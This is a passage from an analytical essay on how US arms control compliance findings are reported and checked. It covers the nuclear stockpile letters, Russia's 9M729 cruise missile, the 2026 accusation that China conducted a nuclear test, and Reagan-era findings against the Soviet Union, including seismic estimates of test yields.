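Inspectors later found uranium particles at two undeclared sites, which helps the administration's case that Iran had been hiding something. But the finding doesn't show that the April text was a fair summary of what the government knew in 2019. A statement about what would follow "were any nuclear material to exist" could not have turned out false, so it deserves little credit for later proving relevant.

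### The nuclear stockpile letters

State had so much control in 2019 because every agency's judgment had to pass through a single document that State drafts. Congress chose a different arrangement for assessing the condition of America's own nuclear warheads. It created the procedure in 2002, and the procedure was in section 2525 of Title 50 for years before Congress moved it to Title 10 in December 2025. The U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* sets out the steps.

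Each year the directors of the three national security laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, assess the nuclear weapons they are responsible for. So does the commander of US Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces. Depending on their role, the four officials judge the safety, reliability, performance or military effectiveness of each type of weapon. They must send their reports by December 1 to the Secretary of Energy or the Secretary of Defense, and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a body of senior officials from both departments.

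The two Secretaries then have until February 1 to give the President every report "without change", along with any comments and conclusions of their own. The President must forward the whole package to Congress by March 15, and he can also add comments. If the Secretary of Energy thinks a laboratory director is too pessimistic about a warhead, he can say so in comments that Congress will see, but he can't edit the director's report. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence* also describes the Secretaries passing on the letters unaltered.

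The President could still delay, so Congress added a backup requirement in 2013, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. If he misses the March 15 deadline, the four officials must brief the congressional defense committees on their reports by March 30. Delay therefore gains him about two weeks, although a briefing gives the committees less to examine than a written report.

Congress also requires each author to state whether an underground nuclear test is necessary to resolve a problem with a weapon. If the answer is yes, the author must identify the test and explain why no alternative would do. Each author must also disclose anything that harms his or her ability to make an accurate judgment, such as a lack of data. In the compliance report, State sometimes explains the limits of its evidence, but the law doesn't require it to.

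The laboratories also check each other. Each director must set up a "red team" of experts, including people from both of the other laboratories, to challenge the assessment. The director's report must summarize and discuss the team's findings. The Energy Department can also have experts from a rival laboratory repeat the evaluation of a warhead, with access to all the test data and the ability to run their own experiments.

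Another section protects the directors personally. Under the U.S. Code's *Advice to President and Congress regarding safety, security, and reliability*, nobody may "take any action against, or otherwise constrain" a director who gives Congress a professional view of the stockpile. Congress has strengthened this rule. The earlier wording, preserved in the U.S. Code, restrained only "a representative of the President" and so did not clearly cover, for example, a superior at the company that runs a laboratory. The current text adds that such advice should be "without regard for politics".

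These rules protect a director's letter once it is written, but they do less about the pressures on a director who is deciding what to write. A finding that a warhead needed an explosive test would start a political fight at home and abroad, and it might embarrass the laboratory that designed the weapon. Los Alamos presents the yearly assessment as a source of "confidence in the health of the U.S. nuclear stockpile", which suggests that the laboratory expects to give a favorable answer. A director could understate a doubt without being asked to. The red team makes that harder, but it reports to the director, and the law requires only a concise summary of its findings for Congress.

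An administration can also influence who directs the laboratories, because they work under contract to the Energy Department, which has a say in the choice. The law forbids retaliation for an opinion, but it cannot stop an administration from preferring candidates whose opinions suit it. The protection for professional views covers directors, heads of weapons plants and members of the Nuclear Weapons Council, but not the staff below them. Those staff are more likely to be in the position of Richard Barlow, an analyst whose career suffered after he challenged what officials told Congress about Pakistan's bomb.

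By law, the whole package, including the technical judgment, goes to Congress only in classified form, so the letters have no public version. This removes any temptation to shade the wording for a public audience, as critics accused the State Department of doing in 2019. But it also keeps outsiders from comparing successive letters the way the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation compared the compliance reports.

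Congress could borrow part of this design for the compliance report by requiring a separate letter from the Director of National Intelligence that State could not edit. In April 2019, such a letter would have put the missing judgment on Iran next to State's paragraph. State must summarize the agencies' conclusions in the annex, but it does so in its own words. The design would not suit the whole report, because intelligence analysts can establish what Iran did with its archive but have no special authority on whether keeping it broke the NPT.

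### The 15-day notification on Russia's missile

Congress tried a quicker and simpler method for Russian missiles that broke the INF Treaty. A December 2017 law, preserved in the notes of the U.S. Code, required the Director of National Intelligence to notify eight congressional committees within 15 days of determining that any development, deployment or test was inconsistent with the treaty. The State Department did not draft the notice, and the law gave neither the Secretary of State nor the President a chance to approve it first.

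A 2014 law covers serious cases missing from the compliance report. When the Secretary of Defense reports one, the President refers it to the Secretary of State, who arranges a review by several agencies and sends Congress the result within 60 days of the referral. This sends the case back to the department that left it out, a problem the 2017 law avoided.

Its weak point was that the 15 days began only when the Director made a determination, and he had no deadline for making one. A Director who wanted to avoid trouble could ask for more analysis, perhaps with good reason, and the 15 days would never begin. Congress would not have known that a determination was pending. The law also required him to decide whether a missile was inconsistent with a treaty, so he might reasonably have wanted to consult State's lawyers first, which would have brought the department back into the process.

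A deadline that ran from the missile test would have had its own drawback, because early intelligence is often poor. After the US strikes on Iran in 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency produced a damage assessment within 24 hours, but with "low confidence" and without coordinating it with the other agencies. Just Security describes how the administration then moved to discredit dissenting views and to delay or restrict the sharing of intelligence with congressional committees. A short deadline could make it easy for an administration to dismiss an unwelcome finding as premature. A better rule might require an early notice that the agencies are examining a possible breach and then, by a fixed date, either a determination or an explanation of the delay.

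Congress had tied the duty to the INF Treaty, so the duty ended when the treaty did in August 2019, less than twenty months after the law passed.

The President also chooses the Director and can dismiss him. According to News Sniffer's *Unwanted Truths*, the intelligence agencies were circulating a first draft of a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, in July 2019. The draft reportedly stated that Russia favored President Trump. The Cipher Brief's *The Dead Drop* relays the allegation that, under a new acting Director, this was softened to a statement that Russia merely expected worse chances of improving relations with Washington under a different president. Michael Morell, a former acting head of the CIA, said that if the story was true, it was the first publicly known case of the agencies tailoring a written product to avoid angering a president.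 The office of the next Director, John Ratcliffe, called the accusations demonstrably false. A rule against changing the agencies' text would not have helped here, because the alleged change was made inside the agencies, before the text was final.

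## What the public version leaves out: the Russian missile and the alleged Chinese nuclear test

Officials can keep a judgment from the public for years without changing it. By the end of 2011, American officials suspected that a Russian cruise missile violated the INF Treaty, but they did not publicly accuse Russia until July 2014. In February 2026, they accused China of conducting a nuclear test in June 2020. The compliance report had not mentioned the test. NATO's members eventually accepted the accusation against Russia, but the one against China remains unproven in public.

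### Russia's cruise missile

The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. It still allowed either country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft at any distance from a launcher on land, as long as the launcher was fixed and used only for testing.

Dan Coats, then the Director of National Intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had exploited this. Russia first flew a missile well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher. Either flight could pass as lawful by itself. An analyst could identify the violation only by knowing that both flights used the same missile, which the distances alone would not show. The United States therefore needed evidence of the missile's identity, and that evidence was probably more sensitive than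 the tracking data.

American officials dated the first suspect tests to 2008. They saw a compliance problem by the end of 2011, and by late 2012 they were briefing senators in closed sessions. The State Department raised the matter with Moscow in May 2013 and told NATO allies in January 2014, and newspapers reported it that month. The public finding came in July 2014, about six years after the first tests. Some of the delay was reasonable, since early tests proved little. Republican critics suspected that the administration had also moved slowly to protect its wider arms control agenda with Russia.

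In the July 2014 finding, State wrote that Russia had broken its obligation not to possess, produce or flight-test a ground-launched cruise missile of the banned range. It did not name the missile, date the tests or describe any evidence. Outsiders could not tell which Russian missile was in dispute, and some analysts guessed wrong. Russia denied the charge, complained that it lacked specifics, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with target missiles, armed drones and a missile defense site in Romania.

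State released more over the next three years. It ruled out two other Russian missiles that analysts had suspected. In the 2017 edition it listed the kinds of information it had given Moscow, including the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies that developed and produced the missile. State did not publish the information itself, but the list made it harder for Russia to claim not to know what the Americans were talking about.

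In November 2017 Christopher Ford, then on the National Security Council staff, gave the missile's Russian designation, 9M729. This probably changed the argument more than any other disclosure. According to American officials, Moscow had until then denied that the missile existed. It now acknowledged the 9M729 but said that the missile complied with the treaty. In January 2019 the Russian defense ministry showed the launch canister to journalists and foreign military attachés and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometers, just below the limit. Few Western officials were persuaded, because a canister doesn't show how far a missile can fly, but the two governments were now arguing about the range of a specific missile.

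In December 2017 the NATO allies said a Russian missile system raised serious concerns. At their July 2018 summit they said the "most plausible assessment" was that Russia was violating the treaty, since it had given no credible answer. On December 4, 2018, their foreign ministers concluded that the 9M729 violated the treaty. A week earlier the Dutch defense minister had said that her country's own intelligence confirmed the missile program.

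The Federation of American Scientists, which also thought that Russia had probably been cheating, gives a political explanation. It says NATO preferred to keep the treaty and press Russia to comply, and backed withdrawal only after the Trump administration had decided on it, to avoid being seen in conflict with Washington. This explains the allies' support for withdrawal better than their belief in the accusation, since they had called a violation the most plausible assessment three months before President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would withdraw. But their final endorsement of the accusation came on the same day that the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. The evidence seems to have mostly persuaded the allies, and the American decision to leave probably determined when they gave that final endorsement.

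The public did not learn how Russia had disguised the tests until four days before that endorsement, more than four years after the original finding. Congress had passed its 15-day notification rule by then, but the rule sped up only the Director's reports to Congress. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

The United States never published its raw evidence, such as tracking data from the flights, so outsiders who believed the accusation in 2019 had to rely on indirect support. The strongest support was that a second government had checked the accusation using its own intelligence, and that Russia had changed its story after the United States named the missile.

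### Six editions on nuclear testing

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force. China, Russia and the United States each observe a voluntary moratorium instead, which is only a political commitment. The United States interprets its own moratorium as "zero-yield", which rules out any test that produces a self-sustaining, or supercritical, chain reaction. The U.S. State Department (2020) conceded that the nuclear powers had never agreed on a written definition of the term. A Russian or Chinese official could therefore approve a very small test and sincerely claim to be keeping the moratorium.

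State also wrote that it covers other countries' moratoria in the report "as a matter of discretion", because the United States does not participate in them. The rule against dropping old issues covers "agreements", so it may not stop State from saying less about Chinese testing from one year to the next.

Russia is also bound by the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which requires it to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons and notify the United States of them in advance. The treaty counts only explosions that release nuclear energy from an "explosive canister", the container around the device, so Russia need not report an experiment if the energy stays inside. China is not a party to this treaty, so State can judge Chinese tests only against the moratorium.

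| Edition (year covered) | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 (2019) | Activity at the Lop Nur test site and blocked monitoring data "raise concerns" | Has conducted experiments that created nuclear yield; number of supercritical ones in 2019, "if any", unknown |
| 2021 (2020) | Concern about possible year-round operation of Lop Nur and lack of transparency | Concerns suspended for 2020, because the pandemic may have curtailed activity |
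| 2022 (2021) | No new issues; concerns remain about Lop Nur | No new developments; concerns remain over past supercritical tests |
| 2023 (2022) | No new issue "for this unclassified section"; concerns remain | Same wording as for China; past supercritical tests noted under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty |
| 2024 (2023) and 2025 (2024) | "No new adherence issues" in the unclassified report; the United States "remains concerned" | Same wording as for China; past supercritical tests noted again |

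State was consistently more definite about Russia than about China. In the 2019 edition, it wrote that Russia "probably" conducted nuclear weapons-related tests between 1995 and 2018. Kimball thinks State appeared to retreat from this in 2020, when it admitted that it did not know how many supercritical experiments, if any, Russia had conducted the year before. But State's 2020 wording about earlier years was firmer, because it dropped the word "probably".

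The 2020 case against China was mostly circumstantial. The State Department pointed to heavy excavation at Lop Nur, chambers for containing explosions, and signs that China might run the site all year. It also accused China of blocking data from monitoring stations on its territory. Kimball reports a different explanation from a spokeswoman for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which is preparing to verify the treaty. She said transmission stopped after the stations finished their certification in 2018 and resumed in August 2019, once the organization and the Chinese operators had settled their contracts.

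In the full text of June 2020, State acknowledged "other, more plausible explanations" for the missing data and wrote only that it "cannot rule out" activity inconsistent with the moratorium. Some news reports had presented the April summary as concluding that China had tested, which Loftis corrected at the time. CSIS's *Decoding the Latest U.S. Report on Arms Control* found nothing "dispositive" in the public observations about Lop Nur, but noted that the classified report might contain more concrete proof.

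The 2021 edition matters most to the later accusation because it covered 2020, the year of the alleged test. State said less about China in it than in the 2020 edition, which had mentioned containment chambers, excavation and blocked data. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* notes that the 2021 comments left out allegations the Trump administration had made. The new Biden administration had good reason to drop the claim about data, which the test ban organization had disputed. But if the government already believed that China had set off a nuclear explosion in June 2020, State toned down its public complaint in the edition that should have contained the finding.

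According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, the 2022 edition identified no new issues with China. In 2023 the U.S. State Department cut the chapter on testing moratoria to a single paragraph and added the qualifier about "this unclassified section". The department kept a version of it in 2024 and mentioned a meeting with Chinese officials the previous November, where the United States had asked for more openness about nuclear weapons.

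In the 2025 edition, the U.S. State Department again limited the statement to the unclassified report. Two pages earlier, it had reported "no new compliance developments" under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty without that limit. A careful reader might have noticed the difference and suspected that an annex contained something new about the moratoria, but could not have told whether it concerned China or Russia, because a single sentence covered both.

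State has occasionally said in advance that it would stop covering a topic. In the 2023 edition, it wrote that it would no longer report on China's promise not to help other countries build nuclear-capable missiles, which is why the next two editions omit Chinese missile transfers. State told readers which other reports to Congress would cover those transfers, but gave its reason for the change only in the classified annex. It gave no comparable notice about nuclear testing.

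### The accusation of February 2026

On February 6, 2026, the day after New START expired, Under Secretary DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-backed forum in Geneva, that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on June 22, 2020. In remarks quoted by TWZ, he said that China had prepared for tests with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons" and that its army had hidden the explosions because it knew they broke test ban commitments. He gave no yield for the June 2020 test, but Hansler and Atwood, in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, reported its yield as "hundreds of tons".

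In the same speech, DiNanno cited the compliance report to support his charge that Russia had conducted supercritical tests. The report's public version contained no such passage about China.

Robert Floyd, the head of the test ban organization, replied the same day that its monitoring network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. He said the network had detected nothing "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on June 22, 2020, and that more detailed analysis had not changed that view.

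Assistant Secretary Yeaw then released some evidence. According to Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026), he told the conference on February 23 that a station in Kazakhstan, part of the same monitoring network, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur. He called it a "probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, and said the signals pointed to a single detonation, which is not typical of mining.

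Seismologists usually tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing two kinds of waves. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and produces mostly compression waves, while an earthquake slides rock past rock and produces stronger shear waves. The ratio of the two can show that an event was probably an explosion, but not that it was nuclear, because ordinary explosives push on the rock in the same way.

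By the time Yeaw gave those details, Floyd had published a second statement, dated February 17, saying that the network had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" on the day of the alleged test. Both were far below its 500-tonne threshold, and he said the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) places the events more than 100 kilometers from Lop Nur, whereas Yeaw placed the explosion at the test site. Few stations pick up signals this faint, so the estimated location could be far off. Yeaw's account, as the Associated Press reports it, does not explain the second event.

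A rough calculation shows why the two sides can both be right about the data. For a fully coupled explosion in hard rock, meaning one packed tightly against it, a common rule of thumb relates magnitude *m* to yield *Y* in kilotons:

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

At magnitude 2.75, the rule gives a yield of about 5 tonnes, which is tiny for a nuclear weapon but ordinary for a quarry blast. Decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a cavity, would weaken the signal. In a 1966 American experiment in a Mississippi salt dome, it did so by a factor of about 70. If China achieved the same reduction, a blast of almost 400 tonnes could have caused the tremor. The seismic record is compatible with DiNanno's "hundreds of tons", but also with a few truckloads of conventional explosive. The rule is less reliable for explosions this small. A factor of 70 is also close to the best a tester could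 hope for, so 400 tonnes is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

The United States is still learning to recognize muffled nuclear tests. In October, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported on an experiment meant to help it detect the kind of testing it accuses China of. The experiment suggests that identifying such a test from seismic signals was not routine in 2020, though it does not weaken the accusation.

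China's ambassador, Shen Jian, called the accusation "completely unfounded" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. The refusal makes China's denial harder to check, but a government with nothing to hide might also refuse to let a rival monitor its test site.

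The test ban treaty provides for on-site inspections that could help, but only once it is in force. The United States and China have discussed substitutes. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report from September that the administration had been quietly talking to China about its arsenal amid doubts over testing. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October that Washington was pushing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. Even if China agreed, visitors arriving more than six years after the alleged test would have trouble finding proof unless China led them to the right tunnel.

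### Why the public report was silent

The simplest explanation is that the government knew about the test and kept it secret until 2026. A former senior official told Hansler and Atwood that the information had been declassified, and Yeaw said the same of the details he gave. The seismic recording can hardly have been the secret, since it came from an international network. But seismic data can't show what yields Chinese engineers designed for or why the army hid its work, so if DiNanno's claims on those points are sound, they must rest on other intelligence, such as intercepts or a human source, which an agency would have good reason to protect.

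The government may instead have reached its conclusion only recently, which would explain why State said less about Lop Nur in 2021. Analysts could easily overlook a magnitude 2.75 tremor until another source gave them a date to check. But there is little evidence for this explanation. TWZ noted in February that it was unclear when American officials had reached their assessment, and neither DiNanno nor Yeaw is reported to have attributed the assessment to new analysis.

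A change in American testing policy better explains the timing, because the accusation became part of the argument for what the United States might do next. In April 2025 State still reported that the laboratory directors and the commander of US Strategic Command saw no current need for explosive tests. In October President Trump announced that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and in November he said in a television interview that China was testing. The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, published in December, did not mention any Chinese tests. Two months later DiNanno suggested that Chinese testing had motivated the President's order. Yeaw went further and told a Washington audience to look to China and Russia for the standard that "equal basis" implied.

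The timing alone is no reason to think the accusation false, because officials could have held a genuine secret for years and released it when it became useful. But an administration that declassifies evidence to support a policy can leave doubts and dissents classified, so the timing does raise the question of what officials left out.

Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, reviews 35 years of American assessments and argues that Moscow's noncompliance closely tracked the global security environment, falling off after the Cold War and returning with renewed rivalry. That may be true, but the assessments would look much the same if Washington had simply been more willing to accuse Moscow when relations were bad, which makes it hard to separate policy from evidence.

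The accusation is also weaker because it was made in speeches, and State doesn't need the concurrence of the Director of National Intelligence for a claim in a speech, as it does for a finding in the compliance report. Neither DiNanno nor Yeaw is reported to have said whether the intelligence agencies agree that China tested, or how confident they are. DiNanno described the test as a fact, while Yeaw spoke of a "probable explosion". A later edition of the report could show whether the Director concurs, but none has come to light, nor has any published intelligence assessment that addresses the claim.

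On the public evidence, a small seismic event probably occurred in western China on June 22, 2020, and it may well have been an explosion. The claim that it was nuclear rests on classified evidence. The missile case gives some reason to take such a claim seriously. But by 2019 outsiders knew which missile was at issue, an ally had independently checked the accusation, and Russia had changed its story. Outsiders have nothing comparable so far for the alleged Chinese test.

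### What silence can tell an outsider

A reader can infer more from a report's silence if officials would probably have disclosed what they knew. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the government knows of a secret test, and an 80 percent chance that it would omit a known test from the public version. If the report does not mention a test, the reader should lower the first estimate only to about 17 percent. If the chance of omission were 10 percent instead, the reader should lower it to about 2 percent.

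Parts of the compliance report come close to the second case. Under the Vienna Document, the United States, Canada, and European and Central Asian states exchange data on their armed forces and announce major exercises. Every participant can see whether a notice has arrived, so the State Department has little to keep secret. It criticized Azerbaijan in the 2023 and 2024 editions for failing to announce an exercise, and added in the 2024 edition that Azerbaijan had since sent a late notice. The 2025 edition has no entry for Azerbaijan, and a reader can fairly infer that the problem had gone away or become minor.

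Nuclear testing is much closer to the first case. The evidence is secret, State covers the moratoria at its discretion, and from 2023 it explicitly limited its statement to the unclassified text. "No new adherence issues" meant only that State had none it was willing to publish. State had less freedom to ignore the missile because the INF Treaty was binding. Even so, the public waited until July 2014 for an accusation that senators had heard by late 2012.

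## How findings about the Soviet Union held up against later evidence

Outsiders can check the Reagan administration's 1980s accusations against the Soviet Union more easily than the claim that China tested a nuclear weapon in 2020, which they still have no good way to check. Soviet and Russian leaders have since admitted to some of the conduct, insiders have defected, and American technicians have measured a nuclear explosion at a Soviet test site.

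### The reports and the dispute over their motive

In 1982 President Reagan set up a senior group to examine suspected Soviet breaches of arms control agreements. Congress then demanded a report, and Reagan sent the first one on January 23, 1984. The Reagan Library (1984) has published his letter and a summary of the findings. The findings cover seven matters, from toxin weapons to a 1981 military exercise that the Soviet Union had not properly announced.

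Reagan's officials graded their accusations on a looser scale than the one officials use today. They called some Soviet conduct a violation outright, a radar "almost certainly" a violation, a missile deployment a "probable" violation, and a number of nuclear tests a "likely" violation. The summary does not define these terms. Officials wrote that the evidence on both the missile deployment and the tests was ambiguous and that they could not reach a definitive conclusion, so a reader cannot tell whether they meant "probable" to be stronger than "likely".

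A year later the administration raised two of its four hedged findings, on the radar and on a new missile, to outright violations and left the other two unchanged. Reagan's covering letter, also published by the Reagan Library (1985), shows that the administration cleared Moscow on two questions under an older missile agreement. He also told Congress that the administration was withholding some other issues from the public for the time being.

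Reagan wrote that he was raising these issues because he wanted genuine arms control. The Soviet news agency Tass called the December 1985 report part of an "anti-Soviet song and dance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’*. The findings were useful to the administration. In May 1986 Reagan decided to stop observing the SALT limits on long-range nuclear weapons, and gave Soviet noncompliance as his main reason. In February 1987 he signed a secret directive on how to present that year's report, now public in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. Officials were to use their briefings to keep up pressure on Moscow and "develop support for appropriate responses". The directive shows that a weaker finding would have been inconvenient, but it does not discredit the findings, because an administration that sincerely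 believed them would have wanted the same.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against long-range missiles. A large radar deep inside a country can help guide such a defense, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each side's territory, facing outward. Radars for tracking objects in space could be built anywhere. The Soviet Union was building a very large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, and said it was for tracking objects in space.

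Nobody disputed where the radar stood, and satellites could photograph it, so the American case depended on showing that it was unsuited to the purpose Moscow claimed. Officials cited its location, the direction it faced and its capability. In 1984 they wrote that it "almost certainly" broke the treaty, and in February 1985 they dropped the qualifier. In their 1987 report, they said that the building had appeared complete from the outside in 1986 and that Moscow had offered no credible alternative explanation (Reagan Library 1987).

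In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar was "a clear violation" of the treaty. According to Ford, the United States had earlier told Moscow that it would sign no new agreement on strategic arms until the radar was dealt with. By the time of the 1991 report, the Soviets had begun to take it down. Bush (1991), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, credited the American demand for strict adherence with positive results.

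Shevardnadze's admission confirmed the finding about the radar but not the administration's larger suspicion. In the 1987 directive, officials wrote under each of six headings about missile defense that the Soviet Union "may be preparing" to defend its whole territory. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, calls the radar a clear-cut violation but says it would have given no militarily significant help in shooting down American missiles. Hafemeister is a physicist who worked on nuclear testing for the State Department and then the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

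### The biological weapons program

In January 1984 the administration found that the Soviet Union was maintaining an offensive biological warfare program and had taken part in making, transferring and using toxins in Laos, Kampuchea (now Cambodia) and Afghanistan. It made both accusations in the same sentence, without qualifying either.

The Soviet biological weapons program was much harder to see than a radar. The best public clue was a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk that killed more than 60 people. American officials traced it to a biological weapons facility, while Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In the 1987 directive, American officials cited continued activity at suspect sites and reports that Soviet scientists might be investigating new classes of agents. A skeptic could have answered that the work at those sites might be defensive.

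Later evidence of a Soviet biological weapons program would have proved the skeptic wrong. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described work on plague as a weapon. Ken Alibek was the deputy head of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that hid much of the program. He moved to the United States in 1992 and described a vast effort that included anthrax and smallpox. Defectors may exaggerate, so an outsider should treat Alibek's details with some care. But the two men came separately, and President Yeltsin's admission in 1992 backs up their central claim. Ford notes that Russia also acknowledged inheriting the Soviet offensive programs.

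Scientists eventually settled the cause of the anthrax outbreak as well. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had considered the tainted meat explanation plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet collapse, he and his colleagues went to Sverdlovsk and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. The US government, which had secret evidence, had been right about the outbreak when Meselson, an outside expert, was wrong.

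These discoveries confirm that the Soviet Union had an offensive program in 1984. They only modestly support the finding, still in the 2025 compliance report, that Russia has one now.

### Yellow rain

In the late 1970s refugees from Laos, many of them Hmong, began reporting that aircraft had released a yellow spray or powder. They said that people beneath it vomited, bled and sometimes died. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence. A laboratory had found trichothecene mycotoxins, poisons made by certain molds, on a leaf and stem from the region. The administration concluded that the Soviet Union had supplied a toxin weapon, and in 1984 it reported this to Congress as a clear violation.

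The first difficulty was that the yellow spots on the leaves and stones refugees handed over consisted largely of pollen. American officials suggested that the weapon's makers might have added pollen to help carry the poison. Meselson and his colleagues found that the grains had lost their protein, as pollen does when a bee digests it, and proposed that the spots were bee droppings. In 1984 he traveled to Thailand with Thomas Seeley, a specialist in bees. They found that Asian honeybees leave the nest in large numbers to defecate, often too high for people below to notice. The droppings fall as a shower of yellow spots over a wide area, and the group was caught in one of these showers.

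Other evidence weakened too. British government scientists tested their own samples for the toxins and found none. An American team that spent about two years in Thailand re-interviewing refugees and collecting samples could not confirm the attacks.

The administration's wording hardly changed. According to the text published by the State Department, officials reported in 1987 that there had been no confirmed attacks in 1986 "according to our strict standards of evidence". They added that several studies of continuing reports had produced no positive results, and concluded that they had no basis for amending the earlier finding. This reasoning is weak, because the new studies would have found nothing whether the attacks had stopped or had never happened. The negative results should therefore have made officials somewhat less confident, especially since people were still reporting attacks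 of the same kind.

Bee droppings convincingly explain the yellow spots, but not why refugees fell ill or why some laboratories reported toxins. Disease, hunger and conventional weapons could account for many of the deaths, and laboratory error or natural mold could account for the toxins. Some researchers still think some kind of chemical attack took place. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reanalyzed declassified American records in 2007 and found strong support, though no definitive proof, for the use of chemical or biological weapons. The US government has never withdrawn the charge. The claim that yellow rain was a Soviet toxin weapon now has little scientific support, but whether anyone used chemical weapons in Laos remains an open question.

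### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limits underground nuclear tests to roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified it by the 1980s, but both had said they would respect it. They had also agreed not to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as a violation. In January 1984 the Reagan administration found that "a number of" Soviet tests were a likely violation.

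#### How geology inflated the estimates

American seismologists could not measure a Soviet test directly, so they worked backward from its seismic magnitude *m* to its yield *Y* in kilotons, as one can with the tremor at Lop Nur. The general formula is:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

The constants *a* and *b* come from explosions of known size, most of which had taken place in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of P waves, the compression waves that arrive first at a distant station. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits P waves well. A bomb of the same size therefore produces a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan, so *a* is larger there.

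If *a* is larger by *d* and the analyst ignores this, the formula gives a yield that is too large by a factor of 10^(*d*/*b*). Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, this small offset causes a large error in the yield. The following figures assume that *b* is 0.75.

| Offset left uncorrected | Estimated yield is too large by a factor of | A 150-kiloton test reads as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.4 | about 200 kilotons |
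| 0.20 | 1.8 | about 280 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 2.9 | about 440 kilotons |

The actual offset was probably close to 0.35 magnitude units. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains how seismologists estimated it. At both sites, they compared P waves with surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. They found that the P waves from Nevada were too weak by 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units.

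The government kept its own values of *a* and *b* for P waves secret, but the Office of Technology Assessment did publish a formula for another type of wave, called Lg, at the Nevada site:

*m* = 3.943 + 1.124 log₁₀ *Y* − 0.0829 (log₁₀ *Y*)²

At 150 kilotons this formula gives a magnitude of 6.0 and a slope of 0.76. It applies to different waves, but it suggests that 0.75 is a reasonable value for *b*.

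The United States had seen the problem in one of its own tests. In 1965 it set off the 80-kiloton Longshot explosion in Alaska, where the rock also transmits P waves well. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. With *b* at 0.75, that error corresponds to an offset of about 0.43.

By the 1980s officials were taking the offset into account, and the dispute was about its size. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, charges that the Carter administration introduced a correction in 1977 to avoid confronting Moscow. It says that tests that had looked like 300 kilotons then appeared to be within the 150-kiloton limit. Halving an estimate takes a correction of about 0.23. If the true offset was 0.35, that correction was too small, and a lawful test of 150 kilotons would still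 have read as about 220. Carter's officials may have welcomed the lower estimates, but the geology justified an even larger reduction.

#### Scatter around the limit

Even with the right correction, some lawful tests will appear to exceed the 150-kiloton limit because measurements scatter. Geophysicist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues used a correction of 0.35 to estimate the yields of the six largest tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. Using P waves alone, they estimated 140, 140, 150, 152, 158 and 176 kilotons. When they included surface waves where possible, the highest estimate fell to 161 and the average was just under 150. This is about what one would expect if the Soviet Union tested up to the limit but not beyond it. With a smaller correction, around ten of more than 200 Soviet tests seemed to exceed the limit. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as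 many seemed to exceed it.

Defense officials made the scatter in yield estimates sound more alarming than it was. They told senators in 1987 that the estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" be as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the chance of a 300-kiloton test reading as 150 or less was under 1 in 40, and that the chance of this happening three times in a row was about 1 in 64,000. This calculation assumes that the errors are random. A mistake in the correction for geology would have shifted every estimate in the same direction, and more tests would not have revealed it.

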